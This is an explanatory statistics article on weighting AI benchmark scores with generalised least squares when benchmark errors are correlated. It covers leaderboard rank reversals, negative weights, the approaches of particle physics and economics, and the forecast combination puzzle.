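# Generalised least squares for combining AI benchmark scores when errors are correlated

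## What a weighting matrix does when benchmark scores are combined

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluators run many benchmarks on each AI model, and leaderboards, which rank models publicly, usually combine the scores into a single number per model. This number estimates the model's capability and depends on how much weight each score gets. Generalised least squares (GLS), which Alexander Aitken described in 1935, is a method for setting the weights when measurement errors are correlated. Benchmark errors are correlated, but most leaderboards combine the scores without accounting for this.

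The weights can decide which of two models scores higher. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compares text-embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can match texts by meaning, and reports two averages of the same scores. On 23 tasks in Indic languages, GritLM-7B leads e5-mistral-7b-instruct by 60.2 to 60.0 if every task counts equally, but trails it by 58.0 to 58.4 if every category of task counts equally. Thirteen of the tasks are classification tasks, so classification makes up 57% of the average over tasks but only 14% of the average over categories. The weight of the one clustering task, where e5-mistral-7b-instruct is nearly five points ahead, rises from 4% to 14%.

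Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measured how often changing the weights changes the leading model on the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, with six benchmarks and 4,576 models. Across 10,000 random sets of weights, the leader changed in 38% of draws, and 23 different models reached first place. When the weights were kept close to equal, the leader still changed in 12% of draws. Two of the benchmarks, BBH (hard reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions across academic subjects), put the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so an equal-weight average counts nearly the same signal twice.

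Some indices set their weights by hand. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives nine evaluations weights of between 5% and 15%, so that knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the total. Raschka (2026), in *aa intelligence index*, lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in those categories, with a total of 26.0. If knowledge work counted for half and each other category for a sixth, the total would be about 31. Two of the nine evaluations, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, both test models on tasks in a terminal, and their combined weight is 25%. Whether that is too much depends partly on how strongly their errors are correlated.

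### The additive model

Any argument about good weights needs an account of where scores come from. The simplest one is additive:

y_mb = c_m + d_b + e_mb

Here y_mb is the score of model m on benchmark b, c_m is the model's capability, d_b is the benchmark effect (high for an easy benchmark, low for a hard one) and e_mb is the error, the part of the score that capability and the benchmark effect don't explain. Adding ten points to every capability and subtracting ten from every benchmark effect would not change any score, so the zero point has to be set by convention, for instance by making the benchmark effects sum to zero. The choice of zero point doesn't affect the ranking, which depends only on differences between capabilities.

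The additive model rests on the strong assumption that, apart from error, the gap between two AI models is the same on every benchmark. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) tests a property of this kind on individual test items before fitting scores as ability minus difficulty. The assumption must fail near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch up, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. A single capability number per model may also be too few. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) found that two factors explain over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they share. The additive model is still the right place to begin because it shows exactly what the weights do.

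What counts as error depends on what the scores are meant to measure. Suppose a developer has trained a model heavily on chess, and it scores above its general level on a chess benchmark. The excess is error in a measure of general capability but not in a measure of chess ability.

### How errors move together

Suppose that the errors of four models on two benchmarks, A and B, were visible, in points:

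| Model | Error on A | Error on B | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Q | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| R | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| S | −3 | −1 | −2 |

The variance is the mean squared distance from the mean. The mean of each column is zero, so the variance is the mean of the squared errors, which is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5 for A and also 5 for B. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or √5 for each. The covariance is the mean product of the two errors, (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, 3/5 = 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1.

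The average of the two columns in the table has a variance of 4. If the columns had no covariance, averaging them would halve the variance, from 5 to 2.5. The variance of a weighted sum is the sum of w_b² Var(y_b) over the benchmarks, plus 2 w_b w_b′ Cov(y_b, y_b′) for every pair. With weights of one half, this gives 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) apply this rule to benchmark scores in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

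The error covariance matrix, Σ, has the variance of each benchmark's error on its diagonal and the covariances between errors off it. Researchers observe the scores but not the errors, and scores are also correlated because capable models do well on nearly every benchmark. We therefore can't tell from the correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro scores how much of the agreement is due to error.

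Errors are correlated for two main reasons. First, benchmarks share items, or the sources and protocols behind them. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of state-of-the-art performance, therefore warns that adding more tasks may not make a ranking more stable. Second, models share a base model, a developer or training data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite an analysis by Burnham that found a component specific to each provider, in addition to general capability.

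### The least-squares estimator

Put all the scores in one long column, y, and all the unknown capabilities and benchmark effects in another, θ. The matrix X has a row for each score, with a 1 under the model that earned it, a 1 under the benchmark it came from and zeros elsewhere (less one column, to fix the zero point). A choice of θ leaves residuals r = y − Xθ. Least squares picks the θ that makes r′Wr as small as possible, where the prime turns a column into a row and W is the weighting matrix. Written out, r′Wr is the sum of W_ij r_i r_j over all pairs of scores, so the diagonal of W sets the price of each squared residual and the other entries set the price of two residuals occurring together. Setting the derivative to zero gives

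θ̂ = (X′WX)⁻¹ X′Wy

If W is the identity matrix, the formula gives ordinary least squares, and every score counts equally. If W is diagonal with unequal entries, it gives weighted least squares. Each entry is usually one over the score's variance, so noisy scores count for less. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses weights of this sort to combine ability estimates from repeated resamplings of test items. If W = Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the full error covariance matrix, the formula gives GLS. *Network Meta-Analysis* (2022) derives GLS by the same steps and calls it the "Aitken estimator". *A Modern Gauss-Markov Theorem?* (2022) sets out the theorem that GLS is the most precise linear unbiased estimator when Σ is known.

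Σ is unknown and large. The score matrix that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled has 84 models and 133 benchmarks. A full matrix would hold 11,172 scores, and Σ would have more than 62 million distinct entries. Feasible GLS replaces the true Σ with an estimate, which requires assuming a good deal about the structure of Σ.

### From a matrix to a list of weights

One common assumption shrinks the problem at a stroke. Suppose that every model has taken every benchmark, and that W contains the same block, W_B, for each model and nothing linking one model to another. W_B has one row and one column per benchmark (8,911 distinct entries for 133 benchmarks, still a lot for 84 models to pin down). Write y_m for the column of model m's scores, d for the benchmark effects and 1 for a column of ones. The fit then minimises the sum over models of

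(y_m − c_m 1 − d)′ W_B (y_m − c_m 1 − d)

Setting the derivative with respect to c_m to zero gives

ĉ_m = w′y_m − w′d̂, with w = W_B 1 / (1′W_B 1)

The second term, w′d̂, is the same for every model, so it does not affect the ranking. The ranking depends only on w′y_m, a weighted average of the model's scores. W_B affects the ranking only through w, which contains the row sums of W_B, rescaled to add up to one.

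For example, three benchmarks might have equal error variances, where A and B are near-duplicates whose errors correlate at 0.9 and C's errors are independent of both. Ordinary least squares gives each a weight of one third. GLS gives 0.256 to A, 0.256 to B and 0.487 to C, which is close to averaging A with B and then averaging the result with C. A model that scores 70, 70 and 52 on A, B and C beats one that scores 66, 66 and 59 by 64.0 to 63.7 under equal weights, but loses by 61.2 to 62.6 under the GLS weights.

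A diagonal matrix with 0.256, 0.256 and 0.487 on its diagonal produces the same w and the same ranking. The correlations give a reason for choosing these weights, but someone could choose the same weights without them. A diagonal matrix can reproduce any w that has no negative entries. On a complete table, then, a non-diagonal matrix must give some benchmark a negative weight to produce a ranking that no diagonal matrix can.

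GLS gives the noisier of two benchmarks a negative weight when the correlation between their errors exceeds the smaller error standard deviation divided by the larger. With standard deviations of 2 and 4 and a correlation of 0.6, the weights are 1.08 and −0.08. The noisier score is mostly error, some of which the cleaner score shares, so subtracting a little of the noisier score cancels some of the shared error. Awkwardly, a model that gains ten points on the noisier benchmark and none on the other drops by 0.8 of a point in the combined score. Longjohn and colleagues require weights of zero or more in their notation, and most index-makers do the same without saying so. This requirement excludes exactly the rankings that only a non-diagonal matrix could produce.

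If the additive model holds, all weights that sum to one estimate the same capabilities, and choosing better weights only reduces noise. But if the true gap between two models differs from benchmark to benchmark, different weights have different estimands (the quantities they would return with unlimited data), and more testing will not remove the difference. GritLM-7B and e5-mistral-7b-instruct may have swapped ranks because of noise, since the gaps between them are only 0.2 and 0.4 of a point, or because they have different strengths.

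### Missing scores and error bars

Real score tables are incomplete. Only 23.3% of the cells in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix contain a score, even after they dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest results. When scores are missing, benchmark effects no longer cancel, because a model that took only hard benchmarks needs credit for their difficulty. The off-diagonal entries also let GLS adjust each benchmark's weight according to which other scores are present. In the example with the near-duplicates A and B, suppose that a model has no score on B. GLS now gives A and C one half each, because A's near-duplicate is missing. Fixed weights of 0.256 for A and 0.487 for C, rescaled to sum to one, would give A only 0.34. A diagonal matrix could match GLS only if its entries were reset for every pattern of missing scores.

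Correlated errors can also change the precision of a ranking without changing the ranking itself. *A rigorous introduction to linear models* (2021) proves that ordinary and generalised least squares give the same estimates for all possible data exactly when the columns of Σ⁻¹X span the same space as those of X. If every model has a score on every benchmark and the same covariance block, this condition holds exactly when every row of the block has the same sum, as it does when all variances are equal and all correlations are equal. Similarly, in laboratory metrology, *Evaluation of Measurement Comparisons Using Generalised Least Squares* (2012) describes participant-specific random effects that do not change the least-squares estimates.

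With six benchmarks and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, the GLS weights are still equal, but the standard error of a model's average is 1.9 times what a calculation assuming independence would give. Correlation between two models' aggregate scores instead reduces the uncertainty in the difference between them. Longjohn and colleagues point out that if the two scores have similar variances and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their difference is about 70% of its value under independence. An evaluator who ignores both kinds of correlation may therefore overstate or understate the evidence that one model is better than another.

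### Stability and accuracy

A ranking is stable under a given change if it moves little when that change is made, and it can be stable under one change but not another. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a stability score for repeated draws of test items. The score is the average agreement between the model rankings from different draws, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. For benchmarks cut to about a third of their items, the stability score averages 0.69, while the reduced benchmarks agree with the full ones at 0.93.

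Rankings can also be tested by leaving out a benchmark. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the six-benchmark average, the new order agreed with the old at a tau of 0.946, but the leader fell to fourth. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), Terra has a small lead over Luna on desirable behaviour, which is reversed by dropping either of two benchmarks. Its lead on undesirable behaviour remains whichever single benchmark is dropped. Another test changes the mix of items within a benchmark. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) reports stable rankings overall, but on four of five benchmarks, models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other changed places more often than chance would explain.

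GLS handles duplicate benchmarks better than it handles other changes. An equal-weight average counts a duplicated benchmark twice, whereas GLS splits roughly one benchmark's weight between the two copies if the correlation it uses is correct. This advantage does not necessarily extend to resampled items, where an estimated Σ may itself change from draw to draw.

Accuracy is how well a ranking matches the order on a stated target, or how well it predicts benchmarks left out of the fit. An alphabetical leaderboard would be stable under every change described here but have no accuracy.

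### Three views of what to do

People who agree that benchmark errors are correlated still disagree about how to weight the scores. Some would estimate the error covariance matrix Σ and use its inverse to set the weights, arguing that ignoring known correlations wastes information. Others would keep equal or diagonal weights and use the correlations only to compute realistic error bars. They doubt that anyone can estimate Σ from a few dozen related models well enough for its inverse to give a reliable ranking.

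A third group would limit the joint weight of related benchmarks without inverting an estimated covariance. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) argues that related benchmarks can add measurements but that their combined influence should be controlled. *MMTEB* crudely applies such a limit by averaging over categories. This keeps thirteen classification tasks from dominating the Indic result, but it gives the only clustering task thirteen times the weight of each classification task.

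## The case for weighting by the full error covariance

The argument for using the full error covariance matrix Σ starts with several scores that measure the same capability. If Σ is known and the weights must sum to one, there is an exact solution for the weights that minimise the combined score's error variance.

### Deriving the weights

Take a single model and subtract each benchmark's effect from the model's score on it, so that what remains is capability plus error. A weighted average of these adjusted scores has an error variance of w′Σw, which is the matrix form of the rule for the variance of a weighted sum. To minimise it while the weights sum to one, add a Lagrange multiplier λ and minimise w′Σw − 2λ(w′1 − 1). Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw = λ1. Multiplying both sides by Σ⁻¹, and choosing λ so that the weights sum to one, gives

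w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1)

With these weights, the variance of the combined score is λ = 1/(1′Σ⁻¹1). The GLS fit gives the same weights on a complete table.

Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one benchmark's error and the error of the combined score. The equation Σw = λ1 means that these covariances are all equal at the minimum variance. If one were lower than the rest, moving a little weight onto that benchmark would reduce the variance further.

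No other weights that sum to one give a lower variance. Any such weights can be written as w + δ, where the entries of δ sum to zero. Their variance is λ + δ′Σδ, because the cross term δ′Σw equals λδ′1, which is zero. If Σ is invertible, δ′Σδ is positive for every nonzero δ, so all other weights give a higher variance. Aitken's theorem extends the result from a single average to regression, including regression on incomplete tables.

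### What the theorem assumes

The theorem compares only estimators that are linear in the scores and unbiased. Valassi and Chierici (2013), in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements*, state its conditions for physics experiments: the measurements are of the same quantity, each is unbiased, and their covariance matrix is known in advance. The errors need not be normally distributed, but if they are, no unbiased estimator, linear or not, has a smaller variance than generalised least squares.

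For benchmarks, the common quantity is the capability c_m in the additive model, and a score is right on average if its expected value is c_m plus the benchmark effect. Leaked test items break this condition because they raise the scores of models trained on them, however many items the benchmark has. GLS accounts for this excess only if Σ includes leakage as a source of error.

The method assumes that Σ is known. Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, points out that the estimate can be biased when estimated uncertainties replace the true ones, particularly if they depend on the measured values. Suppose a detector counts 100 particles in one week and 81 in the next, at the same underlying rate. The usual estimate of a count's variance is the count itself, so the lower count gets more weight and the combined rate is 89.5 per week, instead of the 90.5 that equal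 weights would give.

Test scores above 50% have the opposite bias. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of two 100-item tests, and it scores 94 and 86. The estimated sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n, is less than half as large for the 94 as for the 86, so weighting by inverse variance gives a combined score of 91.4. Lista's remedy is to recompute the uncertainties from the combined value and repeat until the result settles, which here would give each test a weight of one half.

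### The same rule in other fields

Statisticians in several fields have arrived at this formula. Lau (2026), in *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes*, traces its use in biostatistics to O'Brien (1984), who studied how to combine several outcomes into one. By O'Brien's theorem, the best linear unbiased estimate of a single number from a set of unbiased estimates has the weights derived above.

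Anderson introduced the rule to economics in 2008 with an index that weights standardised outcomes by the inverse of their covariance matrix, so that highly correlated outcomes count for less. Lau found 23 articles in five leading economics journals between 2020 and 2024 that used Anderson's index, and 33 that used an equal-weight average of standardised outcomes. Anderson's matrix describes how the outcomes vary, and Lau shows that its inverse does not necessarily give the most precise estimate of a treatment's effect. Similarly, a benchmark index may be less precise if it is weighted by the inverse covariance of the scores instead of the inverse covariance of their errors.

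Particle physicists adopted the method in the 1980s, calling it the "best linear unbiased estimate", and have used it to combine measurements of the top quark's mass from different experiments. Their papers discuss most carefully what happens when the correlations are high or uncertain. The rule also appears in finance. Cadahia Delgado (2026), in *Designing Independent Variation*, applies it to pricing experiments and notes that it also gives the investment portfolio with the least variance.

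### How much precision it gains

In the earlier example of three benchmarks with equal error variances, where A and B correlate at 0.9 and C is independent, the GLS weights were 0.256, 0.256 and 0.487. If each error has a variance of 1, equal weights give a combined variance of (3 + 2 × 0.9)/9 = 0.533. The GLS weights give 0.487, a reduction of about 8.7%. Cadahia Delgado reports the same reduction for this set-up. The standard error falls by only about 4.4%. Inverse-variance weights would not reduce the variance, because they are the same as equal weights when the error variances are equal.

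The 8.7% gain is small, but equal weighting can also make a leaderboard noisier when a good benchmark is added. In the example, the average of A and C has a variance of 0.5, and adding B raises it to 0.533. This can't happen with GLS if Σ is correct, because GLS can give the new benchmark zero weight. The gap between equal weights and GLS grows with the number of near-duplicates. With ten benchmarks whose errors all correlate at 0.9 and one independent benchmark, equal weights give a variance of 0.76 and GLS gives 0.48.

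Equal weights also rest on an assumption about Σ, since they match the GLS weights only if every row of Σ has the same sum. Anyone who expects a plain average to be as precise as possible is therefore assuming that no benchmark's error covaries with the others more than the rest do, unless a smaller variance offsets the difference.

Correlated errors limit what any weighting can achieve. Cadahia Delgado defines an effective number of independent units, 1′R⁻¹1, where R is the correlation matrix. For A, B and C it is 2.05. For N benchmarks whose errors all correlate at ρ, it is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which approaches 1/ρ as N grows. If every pair correlates at 0.5, a thousand benchmarks are equivalent to just under two independent ones.

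Ihsine and Ihsine (2026), in *Governed Human–AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty*, simulated how much accuracy is lost by ignoring correlation. They combined four estimates of the effort a software task would take, modelled on an expert's judgement, an analogy with past work, a formula and an AI forecast. Each estimator kept the same bias and typical size of error while the correlation between their errors rose from 0 to 0.8. One set of weights ignored correlation and was inversely proportional to each estimator's mean squared error. The other used the covariances to minimise the squared error of the combined estimate, with no negative weights allowed. They fitted both sets on 2,500 tasks with known answers and tested them on 10,000 new tasks, in 30 repetitions. The entries below are mean absolute errors.

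| Method | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights ignoring correlation | 0.615 | 0.902 | 1.017 | 1.115 |
| Covariance-aware weights | 0.615 | 0.889 | 0.980 | 1.046 |
| Equal weights | 0.635 | 0.931 | 1.050 | 1.152 |
| Best single estimator | 1.063 | 1.065 | 1.063 | 1.064 |

When the errors of the four sources are uncorrelated, weights that ignore correlation beat the best single estimator by 42.2%. At a correlation of 0.8, they are 4.8% worse than that estimator, while weights that use the full covariance are still 1.7% better than it. The full-covariance weights outperform the weights that ignore correlation by about 1% at a correlation of 0.4 and 6% at 0.8.

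The simulation supports using correlations more than it supports the unrestricted GLS formula, since its best practical method rules out negative weights. It also favoured that method, because Ihsine and Ihsine could estimate the error covariance from thousands of tasks whose true effort they knew. Nobody knows the true capability of even one AI model, so an evaluator has to estimate Σ less directly and gets a noisier estimate.

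### Where negative weights come from

Suppose the errors on a precise benchmark and a noisy benchmark have standard deviations of 1 and 2 points, and correlate at 0.8. The formula gives the precise benchmark a weight of 1.33 and the noisy one a weight of −0.33. Two models both score 60 on the precise benchmark, after adjustment for difficulty. The model that also scores 60 on the noisy benchmark gets a combined score of 60. The model that scores 66 on the noisy benchmark gets a combined score of 58, so its higher score there lowers its rank.

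This counterintuitive result follows from the assumption that both benchmarks measure the same capability. Under that assumption, subtracting the precise score from the noisy one cancels capability and leaves a gap made up only of error. The covariance of this gap with the precise benchmark's error is ρσ₁σ₂ − σ₁² = 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, and the variance of the gap is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂ = 1.8. The best linear prediction of the precise benchmark's error is therefore 0.6/1.8, or one third, of the gap. If the noisy score is six points higher than the precise score, the precise score is predicted to be two points too high, and GLS subtracts those two points.

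The same reasoning explains the threshold stated earlier. The weight on the noisy benchmark is

w₂ = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

The denominator is the variance of the gap, which is positive, so the noisy benchmark's weight is negative exactly when ρσ₁σ₂ exceeds σ₁². Dividing by σ₁σ₂ gives ρ > σ₁/σ₂, a threshold of 0.5 in the example. At a correlation of 0.5, the gap does not help predict the precise benchmark's error, so the noisy benchmark gets zero weight.

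Two benchmarks with equal variances can never produce a negative weight, but three can. Valassi and Chierici derive a general condition, which amounts to regressing one benchmark's error on the errors of all the others by least squares. The benchmark's weight is negative if the coefficients sum to more than one. Suppose that benchmarks A, B and C have equal variances, and that A and B have uncorrelated errors. C combines material from both, so its error correlates at 0.6 with each. The coefficients for C sum to 1.2, and the GLS weights for A, B and C are 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33. Suites that reuse items from older benchmarks could plausibly produce this pattern.

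### The physicists' defence

Nisius (2014), in *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable*, argues that correct inference can require negative weights. If two errors have a strong positive correlation, both measurements probably lie on the same side of the true value. Nisius simulated five million pairs of measurements with standard deviations of 0.85 and 1.15. The true value fell between the two measurements half the time when the errors were uncorrelated, but only about 14% of the time when their correlation was 0.9. A weighted average with no negative weights always lies between the two measurements, and Nisius calls methods that force this outcome "wrong by construction".

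Valassi and Chierici explain the gain in terms of sources of error. Below the threshold, the less precise measurement helps by adding independent evidence. Above it, the measurement helps because an error that affects both measurements affects it more, which makes it possible to estimate that error. A benchmark could help in this second way if, say, a quirk in a shared automatic grader shifted its scores twice as much as those of a more precise benchmark.

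A measurement with a negative weight can therefore still reduce the combined error. In one of Valassi and Chierici's examples, measurements with standard errors of 3.87, 4 and 8 receive weights of 0.4, 0.9 and −0.3, because the errors of the last two correlate at 0.875. Including the third measurement lowers the combined standard error from 2.78 to 2.45. For this reason, Valassi and Chierici object to reporting the absolute value of a weight as the measurement's importance, a common practice in their field at the time.

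The defence depends on how well the correlations are known, and physicists have an advantage here over people who evaluate AI models. They break each uncertainty down into named sources, such as the calibration of a detector's energy scale, and assign a correlation to each source separately. Nisius considers it justified to assume full correlation for a source that one experiment has assessed in the same way for both measurements. Benchmark scores rarely come with a comparable breakdown.

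Even some physicists are cautious. In *Combining parameter values or p-values*, Lyons and Chapon (2018) agree that the best estimate can reasonably lie outside the range of the measurements, but warn that combining highly correlated results may not be sensible. When several groups have analysed much the same data, Lyons and Chapon would rather choose one analysis for its expected sensitivity, before looking at the results, and keep the others as checks.

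### When the assumed correlation is wrong

If GLS assumes a correlation of 0.8, it gives the precise benchmark a weight of 1.33 and the noisy one a weight of −0.33, and the calculated variance is 0.8. If the true correlation is 0.5, the variance with those weights is 1.33. The table compares these weights with three alternatives.

| Weights (precise, noisy) | Variance if true ρ = 0.5 | Variance if true ρ = 0.8 |
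|---|---|---|
| GLS assuming ρ = 0.8 (1.33, −0.33) | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| Precise benchmark only (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Inverse variance (0.8, 0.2) | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| Equal (0.5, 0.5) | 1.75 | 2.05 |

GLS beats equal weights in both columns, even with a badly wrong correlation, because it accounts for which benchmark is noisier. The more important comparison is with the two simple methods that also use this information. GLS beats the precise benchmark alone only if the true correlation is above about 0.69, so an evaluator who believes the correlation is 0.8, give or take 0.2, has no firm reason to prefer the negative weight.

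The combined scores also become unstable. Nisius derives the rate at which the noisy measurement's weight changes with the correlation. When one standard deviation is twice the other, the weight falls nearly eight times as fast at a correlation of 0.8 as at zero. For the model with scores of 60 and 66, raising the assumed correlation from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the combined score from 58.9 to 56.6, a difference that would reorder many leaderboards.

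### Why assuming full correlation is not cautious

An evaluator who assumes the highest possible value for an unknown correlation, expecting to widen the error bars, may narrow them instead. Valassi and Chierici show that raising the correlation between two errors reduces the precision of the combined estimate if both weights have the same sign, and increases it if they have opposite signs. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the claimed variance rises from 0.8 at zero correlation to 1 at a correlation of 0.5, where the weight on the less precise score changes sign. It then falls to 0.54 at a correlation of 0.9 and to zero at full correlation.

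The weights at full correlation are 2 and −1. Someone who used them would claim to know the model's capability without error. If the true correlation were 0.5, the actual variance of the combined estimate would be 4, the same as using the noisy benchmark alone.

Suppose each benchmark's error has an independent part, such as sampling noise, and a part that may be shared. By Valassi and Chierici's condition, assuming that the shared parts are fully correlated is cautious if the product of their standard deviations does not exceed either benchmark's total error variance. Small benchmarks often have enough sampling noise to meet this condition. A model that answers half the items correctly has a sampling standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points on a 200-item benchmark, but only 0.5 on one with 10,000 items. On large benchmarks, the shared part can easily dominate, so assuming full correlation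 becomes risky.

Valassi and Chierici suggest several repairs for when nobody can measure the correlations properly. An analyst can scale the correlations down until the claimed precision is lowest, drop measurements with negative weights one at a time, or cap each covariance at the smaller of the two variances. They try these on four invented measurements. The assumed correlations give a result of 101.3 ± 12.8, with a weight of −0.12 on the noisiest measurement. Dropping that measurement gives 108.2 ± 13.4, and capping the covariances gives 109.2 ± 13.1. The estimate moves by seven or eight units while the error bar hardly changes, so the error bar is a poor guide to how much the assumed correlations matter.

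Nisius rejects these repairs because they alter correlations mechanically, whatever is known about each source of error. He also shows that capping is not always cautious, since it lowers the claimed uncertainty from 1.04 to 0.98 in one of his examples. He would include a measurement only if adding it improves noticeably on the most precise one alone, and then vary the correlations source by source. With a minimum improvement of 1%, this procedure kept five of twelve measurements of the top quark's mass and gave one of the five a weight of −0.06. Letting the correlation of each source fall as far as zero changed the result by a total of 0.26 GeV, well below the combined uncertainty of about 0.9 GeV. A leaderboard could publish the same kind of check, and a negative weight that passed it would be much easier to defend.

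### The economists' objection

Lau's objection to negative weights would apply even if the correlations were known perfectly. Lau requires an index to have nonnegative weights that sum to one, because otherwise the index can fall when every component rises. In a wealth index with a negative weight on cows, a household with more cows and the same other assets counts as poorer. A cash transfer that increased every asset could therefore lower the household's measured wealth.

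A negative weight can also lower an AI model's combined score when the model improves on both benchmarks. With weights of 1.33 and −0.33, a new version that gains one point on the precise benchmark and five on the noisy one drops by a third of a point. On a public leaderboard, a developer could raise a model's rank by making it answer the noisy benchmark badly, an incentive that doesn't arise when particle physicists combine measurements.

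Lau's reanalysis of a randomised trial of cash transfers in Ghana shows how much negative weights can matter in practice. The original analysis combined six measures of social distancing by principal component analysis, which chooses weights that capture as much of the variation in the outcomes as possible. Two of the weights were negative. The index showed a positive effect that was significant at the 1% level, although no single measure showed such an effect. This was partly because the measure with the largest negative effect also had the most negative weight, so it raised the estimated effect on the index. When Lau chose nonnegative weights to minimise the variance of the estimated effect, the effect was smaller and no longer significant even at the 10% level. Negative weights from GLS reverse the sign of an effect in the same way.

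Lau's simplest alternative keeps Σ and the aim of minimum variance but excludes negative weights. For benchmarks A, B and C, the GLS weights are already positive, so the 8.7% reduction in variance remains. For the precise and noisy benchmarks, the best permitted weights are 1 for the precise one and 0 for the noisy one. The variance is then 1, compared with 0.8 under GLS if the correlation is right. This increase is modest given that a better score can then never lower a model's index, and the constraint also protects against the losses that a wrong correlation would cause.

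The physicists and Lau disagree partly because they combine different things. The top quark has one mass, and every experiment measures it, so any gap between two measurements is error. Cows and goats are separate parts of a household's wealth, and a gap between them may just mean that the household prefers cows. Benchmarks fall between these two cases. If a model scores six points higher on the noisy benchmark because it is really better at what that benchmark tests, GLS treats that strength as evidence of error and lowers the model's combined score.

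Lau also allows for this doubt. Each outcome may be biased, meaning that its expected value differs from the target, and the analyst sets a limit, B, on the square root of the sum of the squared biases. To minimise the worst possible mean squared error, the analyst then adds B² to every diagonal entry of Σ before computing the weights. In the example of the precise and noisy benchmarks, the negative weight disappears once B reaches about 0.77 of a point, which is less than the precise benchmark's standard error. In the three-benchmark example, the positive weights change more gradually. They are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42 when B is 1, and they approach one third each as B grows.

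## The case for simple weights, with correlation kept in the error bars

Lau's adjustment moves the weights towards equality as doubt about bias grows. Some evaluators use equal or diagonal weights from the start and use correlations only for the error bars. They argue that equal weights are often close to the best ones, and that weights computed from an estimated Σ introduce new errors.

### When equal weights are already optimal

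Equal weights make Σw proportional to the row sums of Σ, and the minimum-variance condition is Σw = λ1. Equal weights therefore minimise the variance exactly when all the row sums are equal.

GLS can give equal weights even when the correlations differ. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, give examples with four economic forecasts. A benchmark version might have four benchmarks with equal error variances, in which A and B are near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.9, as are C and D, and all other correlations are 0.2. Every row of the correlation matrix sums to 2.3, so GLS gives each benchmark a quarter of the weight. Equal weights were not optimal in the earlier example with three benchmarks because only A and B had a duplicate, which made the row sums 1.9, 1.9 and 1.

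Elliott and Liao also work out how badly an equal-weight average can do when variances are equal and neither the correlations nor the optimal weights are negative. In the worst case, a few forecasts have uncorrelated errors and the rest are partial copies of them. The optimal weights are then equal for the originals and zero for the copies. Suppose ten benchmarks each have an error variance of 1. Two have errors that are independent of each other, and the other eight mix material from both, so their errors correlate at 0.5 with those of each original and at 0.9 with one another. The average of all ten has an error variance of 0.76, while the average of the two originals has an error variance of 0.5. An index-maker who knew where the eight came from could drop them and get the lower variance without estimating any covariance.

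Losses can be larger when variances differ. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues) gives an upper limit on the loss from inverse-variance weights that ignore correlation. The variance under these weights is at most (a + b)²/(4ab) times the minimum, where a and b are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix (the variances of the uncorrelated components that make up the standardised errors). For the three benchmarks, the eigenvalues are 1.9, 1 and 0.1, so the limit is 5.3. With equal variances, the actual ratio is only 1.09. It approaches 5.3 if A is far more precise than B and C, but GLS then achieves its lower variance by giving B a negative weight, which many index-makers would refuse to do anyway.

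### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have compared this formula with plain averages for more than fifty years, and the plain average has often done better on new data. Bates and Granger derived the minimum-variance weights for pairs of forecasts in 1969, and Newbold and Granger extended them to larger sets in 1974. In 2004, Stock and Watson found that plain averages often did better for forecasts of output growth in seven countries, and called this the "forecast combination puzzle". Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecast combinations* that plain averages have remained hard to beat. In the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series.

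The usual explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the weights. Claeskens and colleagues work through the case of two forecasts, y₁ and y₂, with an estimated weight w on the first. If the data used to estimate w are independent of the forecasts, the variance of the combination is

(variance at the average weight) + Var(w) Var(y₁ − y₂)

In the last section's example, a precise and a noisy benchmark had errors correlated at 0.8. GLS reduced the variance from 1 to 0.8, and the gap between the two scores had a variance of 1.8. If the estimated weight has a standard error of one third, the second term is 1.8/9 = 0.2, which cancels the reduction from GLS.

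If the weights and the forecasts come from the same data, the combination is also biased, by Cov(w, y₁ − y₂), even when each forecast is unbiased. The particle counts in the last section had this problem, because the lower count received more weight for being low.

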